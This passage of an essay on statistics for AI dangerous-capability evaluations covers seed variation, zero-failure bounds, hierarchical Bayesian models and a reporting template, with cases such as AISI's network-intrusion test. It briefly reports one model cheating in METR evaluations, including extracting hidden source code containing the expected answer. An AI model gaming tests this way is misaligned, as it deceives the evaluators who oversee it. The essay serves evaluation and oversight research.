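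*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports more variation among eight models with 1.3 billion weights, trained with different seeds. Their accuracy could differ by 2 to 4 percentage points. Substantial variation remained in a further test in which every model saw the data in the same order and only the initial weights differed.

The overall score varied more with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model with about 35 billion weights to reason in Greek, training only small added components called adapters. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The model that scored 68.7 left out the requested answer line on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, so its low score was not purely a loss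 of ability. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that about one run in three fails this way, but with only three runs, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

The random seed used in fine-tuning can also affect some traits more than others. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), models fine-tuned on the same data with three different seeds differed slightly less in their MMLU scores than in their cognitive biases. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another.

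These results do not contradict the split that Zhao and colleagues found. One run may do well by chance on one skill and another run of the same recipe on a different skill, so their averages over thousands of questions can be nearly the same. An inability claim is about a single capability, which is closer to the single skills that Baherwani and colleagues tested than to these averages. Stable averages are therefore only weak evidence that one run represents the recipe.

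### From small models to frontier models

Some evidence suggests that large models trained with the same recipe are more alike than small ones. All ten of the larger Pythia runs learned to repeat the digits, and the larger Qwen model learned the MMLU format more reliably. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much the next-token probabilities of the Pythia models varied with the seed. Late in training, runs of the larger models slowly became more alike, but runs of the smallest did not.

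Although the runs came to agree closely about common words, they ended up further apart on rare ones than they were before training, when every model gave all tokens roughly equal probabilities. Dangerous capabilities often depend on specialized knowledge that is rare in the training data. If the same pattern holds for larger models, siblings would differ most in that knowledge.

Copying digits is a borderline skill for a model with 14 million weights and an easy one for a model with 410 million, but other skills are borderline for the larger model. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities deliberately test frontier models near the limit of what they can do. Agreement between large models on easy skills therefore does little to support an inability claim, since such claims are never about easy skills.

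The studies also used models far smaller than those at the frontier. The largest model that any of them pretrained repeatedly had 3 billion weights. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten runs with 7 billion, but the checkpoints are not public. The 35-billion-weight result comes from fine-tuning alone. An evaluator can conclude from this evidence that runs of one recipe sometimes split, but can't estimate how often this happens at the frontier.

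Frontier developers also train models extensively with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Runs of this stage can also end with different capabilities. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026), six of eight runs with the most effective training method learned to solve several classes of equation. Stalled runs mostly solved equations from the easiest class. The researchers tested three natural explanations for the stalling, including a loss of capacity in the network, and found no evidence for any of them.

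The 95% bound doesn't use any knowledge about training, so an evaluator who has some can still improve on it. Suppose the evaluator starts out 90% confident that a task is out of reach for every run of the recipe, and gives a 10% chance that it is near a threshold where half the runs succeed. After one failed run, the chance that the next run would succeed is 2.6%. If the evaluator had started with even odds, it would be 17%.

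The answer depends mostly on the starting odds, which the small-model studies can't provide for a frontier model. A record of how far each attempt got can help the evaluator set them.

### What cheaper experiments leave untested

Yamaguchi and colleagues report that training their 3-billion-weight model on 21 billion tokens took about 1,136 graphics-processor hours. The 59 runs needed to bring the bound below 5% would take about 67,000 hours, even though the model is small and its training run is short. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not have the resources to repeat every configuration even three times. But 59 attempts with a finished model would cost only about $590 at the $10 per run that AISI paid in its March 2026 study.

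Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper ways to estimate how much runs vary. Each one leaves something important untested.

| Cheaper experiment | What varies | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Partial retraining | The starting values of a few layers, and what the model learns afterwards | A different start for all the other layers |
| Repeated post-training | The order of the examples and, if the developer uses adapters, their starting values | Other pretraining runs |
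| Late checkpoints from one run | The last part of training | Other seeds and data orders |
| Many small models | Everything the seed controls | Models of the size in question |

Using late checkpoints requires no extra training, because developers save them anyway. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating noise from the variation among the final checkpoints of one run, since training large models with several seeds is too expensive. This is a reasonable way to judge whether a small difference between average scores is meaningful, but it works badly for a skill that a run either learns or doesn't. Baherwani and colleagues found that once a model had learned one of the skills they studied, it did not lose it again. The last ten checkpoints of a run would therefore all pass or all fail, so the variation within each run would be zero even if only half of all runs succeeded.

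Repeated post-training has a similar weakness. Post-training is the stage in which a developer turns a model that continues text into a useful assistant, and it costs much less than pretraining. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 small models. Refusal patterns correlated at 0.98 between separately post-trained copies of one pretraining run, but at only 0.81 across pretraining seeds. If capabilities behave the same way, ten post-trained copies of one run that all fail are little better evidence about the recipe than one copy that fails.

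Partial retraining, as Zhao and colleagues used it, disturbs the model more deeply. But the lower layers start with what they learned in the original run, so the 80 models are not independent. The method may also create differences that would not occur in ordinary training, because it damages a working model and then measures how well the model recovers. The team's training data was too limited for a full recovery. An evaluator can use partial retraining to test whether a skill is fragile, but not to estimate what share of full training runs would learn the skill.

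Training many small models shows most faithfully what effect the seed can have, but these models are smaller than the one being tested. They are most useful if the developer trains them at several sizes and looks at how the share of successful runs changes with size.

A success in any of these experiments is more informative than a failure. If one of ten post-trained copies breaks into the network, the evaluator knows the recipe can produce a model with that capability, provided the copy's post-training was part of the recipe.

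### Claims that need a new run or a new test

An updated model needs a new test, but it doesn't need sibling models, because the developer has already trained the new checkpoint and the evaluator can test it directly. The evaluator can still use the old log to choose scaffolds and tasks. Even a small update needs a new test. Changing only the seed moved the score of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's fine-tuned model by almost 8 points, so an evaluator cannot assume that a short round of training leaves a model's abilities unchanged.

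Fine-tuned versions are a harder case when the weights are public, because the evaluator cannot test versions that other people have not made yet. The fine-tuning run is a sensible replicate here, and a practical one, since Kirouane and Petrocheilos did all their training on a single machine with eight graphics processors. If an evaluator fine-tunes a model ten times on relevant data and all ten versions fail, the 25.9% bound applies to further runs of that fine-tuning procedure.

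That bound is too high to rule out success by a determined attacker, who can fine-tune the model repeatedly and keep the best version. If 20% of fine-tuning runs produce a model that can do the task, an attacker who tries ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one. The attacker may also use different data. The evaluator therefore has to search for the most effective fine-tuning method, as with scaffolds, and repeat runs so that an unlucky seed does not make a working method look ineffective.

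A claim that some change to the recipe removed a capability requires several runs with the change and several without it. This applies to the developer who filters virology texts out of the training data. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the usual formula for the number of runs on each side:

*n* ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)².

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their seed, and Δ is the difference the researcher wants to detect. The two constants give a test at the 5% level a 90% chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated σ at 4.4 points, so they would have needed about 11 runs in each group to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points.

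The estimate of σ comes from only three runs, and its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. For the same 6.3-point effect, the formula gives 3 runs at the low end of that interval and 406 at the high end. The formula also assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve, which would be wrong if the runs split into two groups. In that case, the developer should compare the share of successful runs with and without the filter.

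Forecasts for the next model are the hardest to support. That model will usually be larger or use different data, so repeating the present recipe would not be enough. Allen-Zhu's 1.3-billion-weight models could only guess at a simple puzzle that gave the birth years of three people, stated who else was born in the same years, and asked when those others were born. Fifty more seeds might all have failed too, giving a tight bound for models of that size, but that bound would have been useless for forecasting today's frontier models, which solve far harder problems.

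Zhao and colleagues recommend predicting both the probability that a run learns the skill and how well a successful run performs. A developer could estimate both by training many small models at several sizes. A few runs succeed at sizes where most still fail, so one success among fifty small models would be an early warning. A developer who trained only one model at each size would probably miss it.

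Fine-tuning can provide another warning. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Snell and colleagues, in which models fine-tuned on a task sometimes acquired a skill at a smaller size than usual. If a developer fine-tunes the current model on practice networks and it learns to break into new ones, the next model may be able to do so without special training. If the current model still fails after fine-tuning, the developer has somewhat more reason for optimism about the next model but will still have to test it.

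## How should an evaluator report what one model's failures show?

Different readers will draw different conclusions from an accurate report that a model failed all 1,000 attempts. A developer may see a reason to skip testing the next version, and a regulator may conclude that no user will succeed. To prevent such misreadings, the evaluator has to say which parts of the test varied and which stayed the same. A good way to check is to write a statistical model with a term for each part, because it shows which effects the evaluator could have measured from the log.

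### One equation for the whole test

Let *p*ᵣₛₜ be the chance that the checkpoint from training run *r* succeeds in one attempt at task *t* with scaffold *s*. Statisticians usually model the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Log-odds of 0 mean a success rate of 50%, and log-odds of −5.8 mean about 0.3%. For a fixed budget, the model is

ln(*p*ᵣₛₜ / (1 − *p*ᵣₛₜ)) = *b* + *R*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *T*ₜ + *C*ᵣₛₜ.

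*b* is the average for the recipe over all scaffolds and tasks. *R*ᵣ is how much better or worse this run is than the recipe's other runs, and *S*ₛ and *T*ₜ are the same measure for the scaffold and the task. *C*ᵣₛₜ is the effect of particular combinations, such as a scaffold that suits one task. *R*ᵣ, *S*ₛ, *T*ₜ and *C*ᵣₛₜ each vary around zero with their own standard deviation. The attempt has no term because its result is a coin toss with probability *p*ᵣₛₜ.

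Each attempt is nested inside one combination of run, scaffold and task. Scaffolds and tasks are crossed, so the evaluator can try every scaffold on every task without building new practice networks for each scaffold.

| Part of the model | Number in the 1,000-attempt log | What the log can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 50 per task | Chance variation within a task, if some attempts succeed |
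| Task, *T*ₜ | 20 | Variation between tasks, if some attempts succeed |
| Combination, *C*ᵣₛₜ | 1 per task | Nothing separate from the task |
| Scaffold, *S*ₛ | 1, which the evaluator chose | Nothing until the evaluator adds scaffolds |
| Budget | 1, which the evaluator chose | Nothing about larger budgets |
| Training run, *R*ᵣ | 1, which the developer supplied | Nothing, and the evaluator usually cannot add runs |

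With one run and one scaffold, *b*, *R*₁ and *S*₁ are the same in every attempt, so the log can only be used to estimate their sum. Suppose the sum is −5.8. The recipe may be very bad at the task, or the scaffold may be poor, and the log would look the same either way. If the scaffold accounts for −4 of the total, an average scaffold would raise the log-odds to −1.8, a success rate of 14%.

### What HiBayES does with the levels that vary

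AISI has released software for fitting models of this kind. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluation data as repeats within questions, questions within subject areas, and subject areas within broader domains. The method is Bayesian, so the evaluator starts with a probability distribution for each unknown, called the prior, and the software uses the results to update it to a new distribution, called the posterior.

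The software estimates all the levels together, so each group's estimate also uses results from the other groups. If a model has only five attempts at one task and fifty at each of the rest, the estimate for the task with five attempts moves towards the average of the others. The fewer results a group has, the more its estimate moves. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions, where it scored about 47%, and 6,768 reasoning questions, where it scored about 84%. The average over all the questions is 78%, which is close to the reasoning score mainly because there were more reasoning questions. HiBayES put the model's overall ability about midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to include both. This is a better estimate of the model's general ability because the wide interval reflects that the data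 cover only two domains.

Their example with AI agents is closer to a test for dangerous capabilities. They ran four models on the 165 GAIA tasks, ten times per task, and found that agents usually passed all ten attempts at a task or failed all ten. They therefore gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a distribution that can concentrate near 0 and 1. This version of the statistical model also included a term for reasoning effort, which is how much an AI model thinks before it acts.

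Two of the four models, o1 and o3-mini, ran at several levels of reasoning effort, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 ran only without reasoning. An evaluator can therefore use the data to estimate how extra reasoning affected o1 and o3-mini, but any such estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 would have to come from the prior or from the other models. An evaluator can measure the effect of a setting only by varying it.

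Where levels do have several members, hierarchical Bayesian models seem to work well. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares them with three simpler methods, including the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. Their estimate of the effect of reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's. The comparison comes with the HiBayES software, so it is not neutral.

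Luettgau and colleagues recommend HiBayES particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a more conservative software package, evalstats, which reports no statistics for fewer than 15 observations. Partial pooling can justify using fewer observations if there are related groups to borrow information from, but a level with only one member has no such groups.

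### The prior for a level with one member

If the evaluator has tested only one training run, the posterior for the variation between runs is the same as the prior. The software will still print an interval for the next run, and readers could mistake it for an empirical result.

Suppose the tested checkpoint succeeds in 0.3% of attempts, and the evaluator wants to know the chance that another run of the recipe would succeed in more than 5%. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs, in log-odds. If the evaluator has no other information about the recipe's average, the next run's log-odds follow a bell curve centred on the tested run's log-odds, with a standard deviation of √2 × σ. The √2 is there because both runs can differ from the recipe's average.

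| Assumed standard deviation between runs | Chance that the next run succeeds in more than 5% of attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Practically zero |
| 0.5 | About 1 in 40,000 |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 16% |

The log gives no reason to prefer one row over another. Luettgau and colleagues use quite different priors for the variation between models in their examples. One puts a 95% probability on a standard deviation below about 0.2, and the other on one below about 1. Either may be reasonable in an example with thousands of answers per model, but using either for training runs would determine the result before the test began. Assuming a bell curve also rules out recipes whose runs split into a group that learns the skill and a group that doesn't, as some small models did.

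The prior for the average success rate needs the same care. In the HiBayES examples, it is centred on log-odds of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, which suits ordinary benchmarks but places any success rate below 1% more than four standard deviations from the centre. With 1,000 failures and no successes, a simple model with this prior and no task effects would estimate a success rate of about 0.5%, which is higher than the 0.3% upper bound that the same failures give without any prior.

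Luettgau and colleagues respond to the common complaint that priors are subjective by noting that they are at least explicit, so other researchers can criticize them. They suggest basing priors on experience with models from the same family or developer, and simulating data from the prior to check that it is sensible. For the variation between training runs, an evaluator could take a value from repeated runs of smaller models, state where it came from, and show how the result changes with a larger value. If the conclusion depends on which value is chosen, the report should not extend its claim to another training run.

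### What GPT-5.6 Sol's failures showed

AISI's Zero Energy test provides a useful comparison for one model's failures. It simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI designed the test with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and had experts review the network's security. AISI had deliberately planted a weak route for models to find in earlier tests, but it planted none in Zero Energy.

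GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut off its twelfth. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

| Feature of the test | What AISI's test used |
|---|---|
| Runs | 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 for GPT-6 Astra, one of them cut short |
| Spending | Median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra |
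| Human help | None |
| Safeguards | Cyber safeguards switched off |
| Starting position | No login credentials, but more internal access than AISI intended |
| Defenders | Automated security controls, but no security team responding |
| Internet access | None |
| Size of network | Smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users |

Neither Thesis9 nor EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the number of Sol's attempts, its token budget or its scaffold. Readers of those accounts therefore cannot calculate a bound for Sol. If it had 12 attempts, like the other two models, the zero-success bound is 22%. With five attempts it would be 45%. The strongest inability claim that 12 failures could support is this:

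*The GPT-5.6 Sol checkpoint that AISI tested, with its cyber safeguards off and with AISI's scaffold, prompts and budget, would break into Zero Energy in at most 22% of attempts that start with the same access, without internet or active defenders.*

A 22% success rate would still be alarming, because someone who tried three times would have a better than even chance of getting in.

Some of the conditions make Sol's failures more informative. With the safeguards off, evaluators are less likely to mistake a refusal for inability. The setup error gave the models a head start, and AISI says they began as if an attacker already had a foothold. A model that fails from there would probably also fail from the harder starting point AISI intended, and adding a team of defenders would hardly have helped it. The lack of internet access makes the failures less informative, because an attacker outside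 the test could let the model look things up.

EconoTimes calls Sol the control model, but the Astra models are the more important control for a claim about inability. Their successes prove that the network could be breached and that the test environment worked, so a broken login page cannot explain Sol's failures. Sol may still have lacked a suitable prompt or enough tokens. Thesis9 reports AISI's caveat that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, which rules out an elicitation claim.

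Zero Energy is also a single task, however many times a model attempts it. Because Sol never broke into this one network, the upper bound on the share of similar networks it could break into is 95%. Sol clearly has a good deal of hacking ability. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it averaged 94% on short challenges in network attack simulation and 85% on challenges in finding and exploiting weaknesses. A wider claim based on its failures at Zero Energy would be misleading, because that task is much longer and its target is better defended.

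Irregular also concluded that the abilities it saw in GPT-6 Astra did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI then reported that the same model had broken into Zero Energy, which AISI describes as hardened, in every completed run. Both statements can be true because the targets and test conditions differed. But shortening Irregular's conclusion to "GPT-6 Astra cannot attack hardened networks" would have made it false.

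Successes need bounds too. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, which means, at 95% confidence, that it succeeds in at least 78% of such runs. The lower bound for GPT-6 Astra is 76% if the interrupted run is left out and 66% if it counts as a failure. Leaving it out is reasonable because the fault had nothing to do with the model, and AISI discloses the exclusion by writing "every completed run".

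### When hard tests are scarce

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI had expected it to stay difficult for some time. Two models solved it the first time AISI used it. METR has the same problem with a much larger set of tasks.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (March 2026) explained why METR's time-horizon estimates had become noisier. METR had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and it more often had to guess how long the long ones would take a person. The best models were also close to solving the whole set. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

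The upper end of that interval matters most for an inability claim. A reader who sees only "12 hours" may infer that the model would usually fail at a 40-hour task, but the interval allows for a model that would usually succeed. Running Opus 4.6 more often on the same tasks would narrow the interval only a little, because there are too few long tasks.

The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring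 philosophical arguments.

"None was useful" means zero successes, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many designs the researchers read. Ten independent designs would give an upper bound of 26% on the success rate, and a hundred would give 3%. An expert has to spend time reading each attempt at such a task. The equation above also leaves out variation between judges, since another researcher might have found some of the designs useful. An evaluator who relies on human judgment should therefore report the number of judges and how often they agreed.

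Cheating can complicate automatic scoring. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR found that the measured time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts.

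If an evaluator counts every forbidden solution as a failure, a model may appear unable to reach a goal that it reached several times by breaking rules a criminal would ignore. But some forbidden solutions work only in the test, such as reading the answer from a test file, which would be useless against a real network. The evaluator should therefore report disqualified successes separately and say whether the same approach could work outside the test.

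### What a safety rating applies to

The rules that developers follow when they choose safeguards do not all have the same unit of interest.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its thresholds for "a model". A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level below, at High. This rating implies that Sol lacks the abilities that define the Critical level, which is an inability claim. The threshold uses the word "can" and doesn't specify a scaffold or budget, so the claim is closer to an elicitation claim than to a protocol claim. Twelve failures at one network would be far too little evidence to support it on their own.

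OpenAI was more careful about the first Astra model. Before the release, it said the model's preliminary results were too strong to rule out Critical capability. This wording puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model lacks the capability.

A model's name can also cover several versions. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, then launched the model with tighter safeguards. OpenAI also offers approved security professionals a version that refuses less often. METR received two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, the final checkpoint and one that OpenAI calls "railfree". Testing a less restricted version makes sense because it shows more of what the weights can do. The evaluator's report still has to name the version tested, because a failure by a restricted version may only show that the restrictions worked.

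A model's weights sometimes change while its name stays the same. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. The first completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and the second in 6 of 10. That difference could easily be luck, since two equally good checkpoints with nine successes between them would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time. But the second checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. The statement "Claude Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower" would have become false with the second checkpoint.

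A single model is the wrong unit for assessing one of Anthropic's thresholds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic crosses the threshold when AI capabilities advance at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and when AI's own contribution plausibly explains the change. An investigator has to study the company's progress to assess this, because a checkpoint could fail every research task in a test while teams of people and models together still crossed the threshold.

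The EU's AI Act puts a model in its systemic-risk tier if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, objects that this treats capability as something fixed in training. DeepSeek-R1 took about a third as many calculations to train and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1, a model that also reasons at length before it answers. Caparelli Piochi wants to add technical annexes to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget customers can set and test for dangerous capabilities at that budget.

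Under this proposal, an evaluation would cover a model together with a budget, as in a capability curve. A provider that doubled the maximum budget would then have a clear reason to test again, even if the weights stayed the same, because it had not tested the model under those conditions. The idea works less well for models with public weights, whose users set their own budgets. For these, Caparelli Piochi asks only for disclosure in the model's documentation.

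### A template for the report

An evaluator can borrow several items from Lin's checklist for psychologists. Researchers should define the unit of analysis and the intended scope before collecting data, and afterwards report the number of groups, the intraclass correlation and the stopping rule. An evaluator who decides in advance which claims the test will not support is less likely to widen the claim after a long run of failures.

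Suppose an evaluator learns from the 1,000-attempt log and designs a better test. Engineers build 60 practice networks independently, choosing each design at random from a written list of company types and security measures. The model makes ten attempts at each network, five with each of two scaffolds, and all 600 attempts fail. The template needs six entries.

| Entry | What to state | Invented example |
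|---|---|---|
| Unit of interest | The exact thing the claim is about | One checkpoint, identified by the checksum of its weights, with safeguards off |
| Frozen | Everything that stayed the same | Weights, serving software, temperature of 0.8, starting access, no internet, no active defenders |
| Varied | What changed, and how many of each | 60 networks, 2 scaffolds, 5 attempts per network with each scaffold |
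| Budget | The limit, and how many attempts reached it | 50 million tokens per attempt; 30 of 600 attempts reached the limit |
| Bound | A figure for each quantity, at 95% confidence | At most 1.0% average success on these networks with either scaffold; at most 4.9% of networks from the same list broken into within ten such attempts |
| Claim not supported | The broader conclusions that readers might draw | That the checkpoint would fail with other scaffolds, larger budgets or fine-tuning, or that another checkpoint would fail |

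The 1.0% bound comes from the 300 attempts with each scaffold and applies even to the better scaffold. The 4.9% bound comes from the 60 networks. Neither bound depends on the intraclass correlation, which cannot be estimated from the log.

The budget entry keeps readers from treating the 1.0% as stronger evidence than it is. If all 30 interrupted attempts would have succeeded with more tokens, the success rate without a limit would be about 5%. The evaluator could rerun those 30 with a larger budget, using much less compute than repeating the whole test.

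Beside the table, the evaluator should also report that a security professional broke into 12 of the 60 networks under the same conditions, which shows that at least those 12 could be broken into. The evaluator should also disclose that in four attempts the model reached the goal through a fault in the simulation software, and that these were counted as failures because no real network runs that software. Readers who disagree can then see that the log would otherwise contain four successes.

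The report's opening summary could then read: "With up to 50 million tokens per attempt and either of two scaffolds, this checkpoint did not break into any of 60 practice networks by a route that would exist outside the simulation. We did not test larger budgets, other scaffolds or other checkpoints." If the developer updates the weights, the first entry no longer describes the model people use, and the evaluator has to rerun the test. If the developer only raises the token limit to 200 million, the evaluator can keep the networks and scaffolds and begin with the 30 attempts that ran out of tokens.
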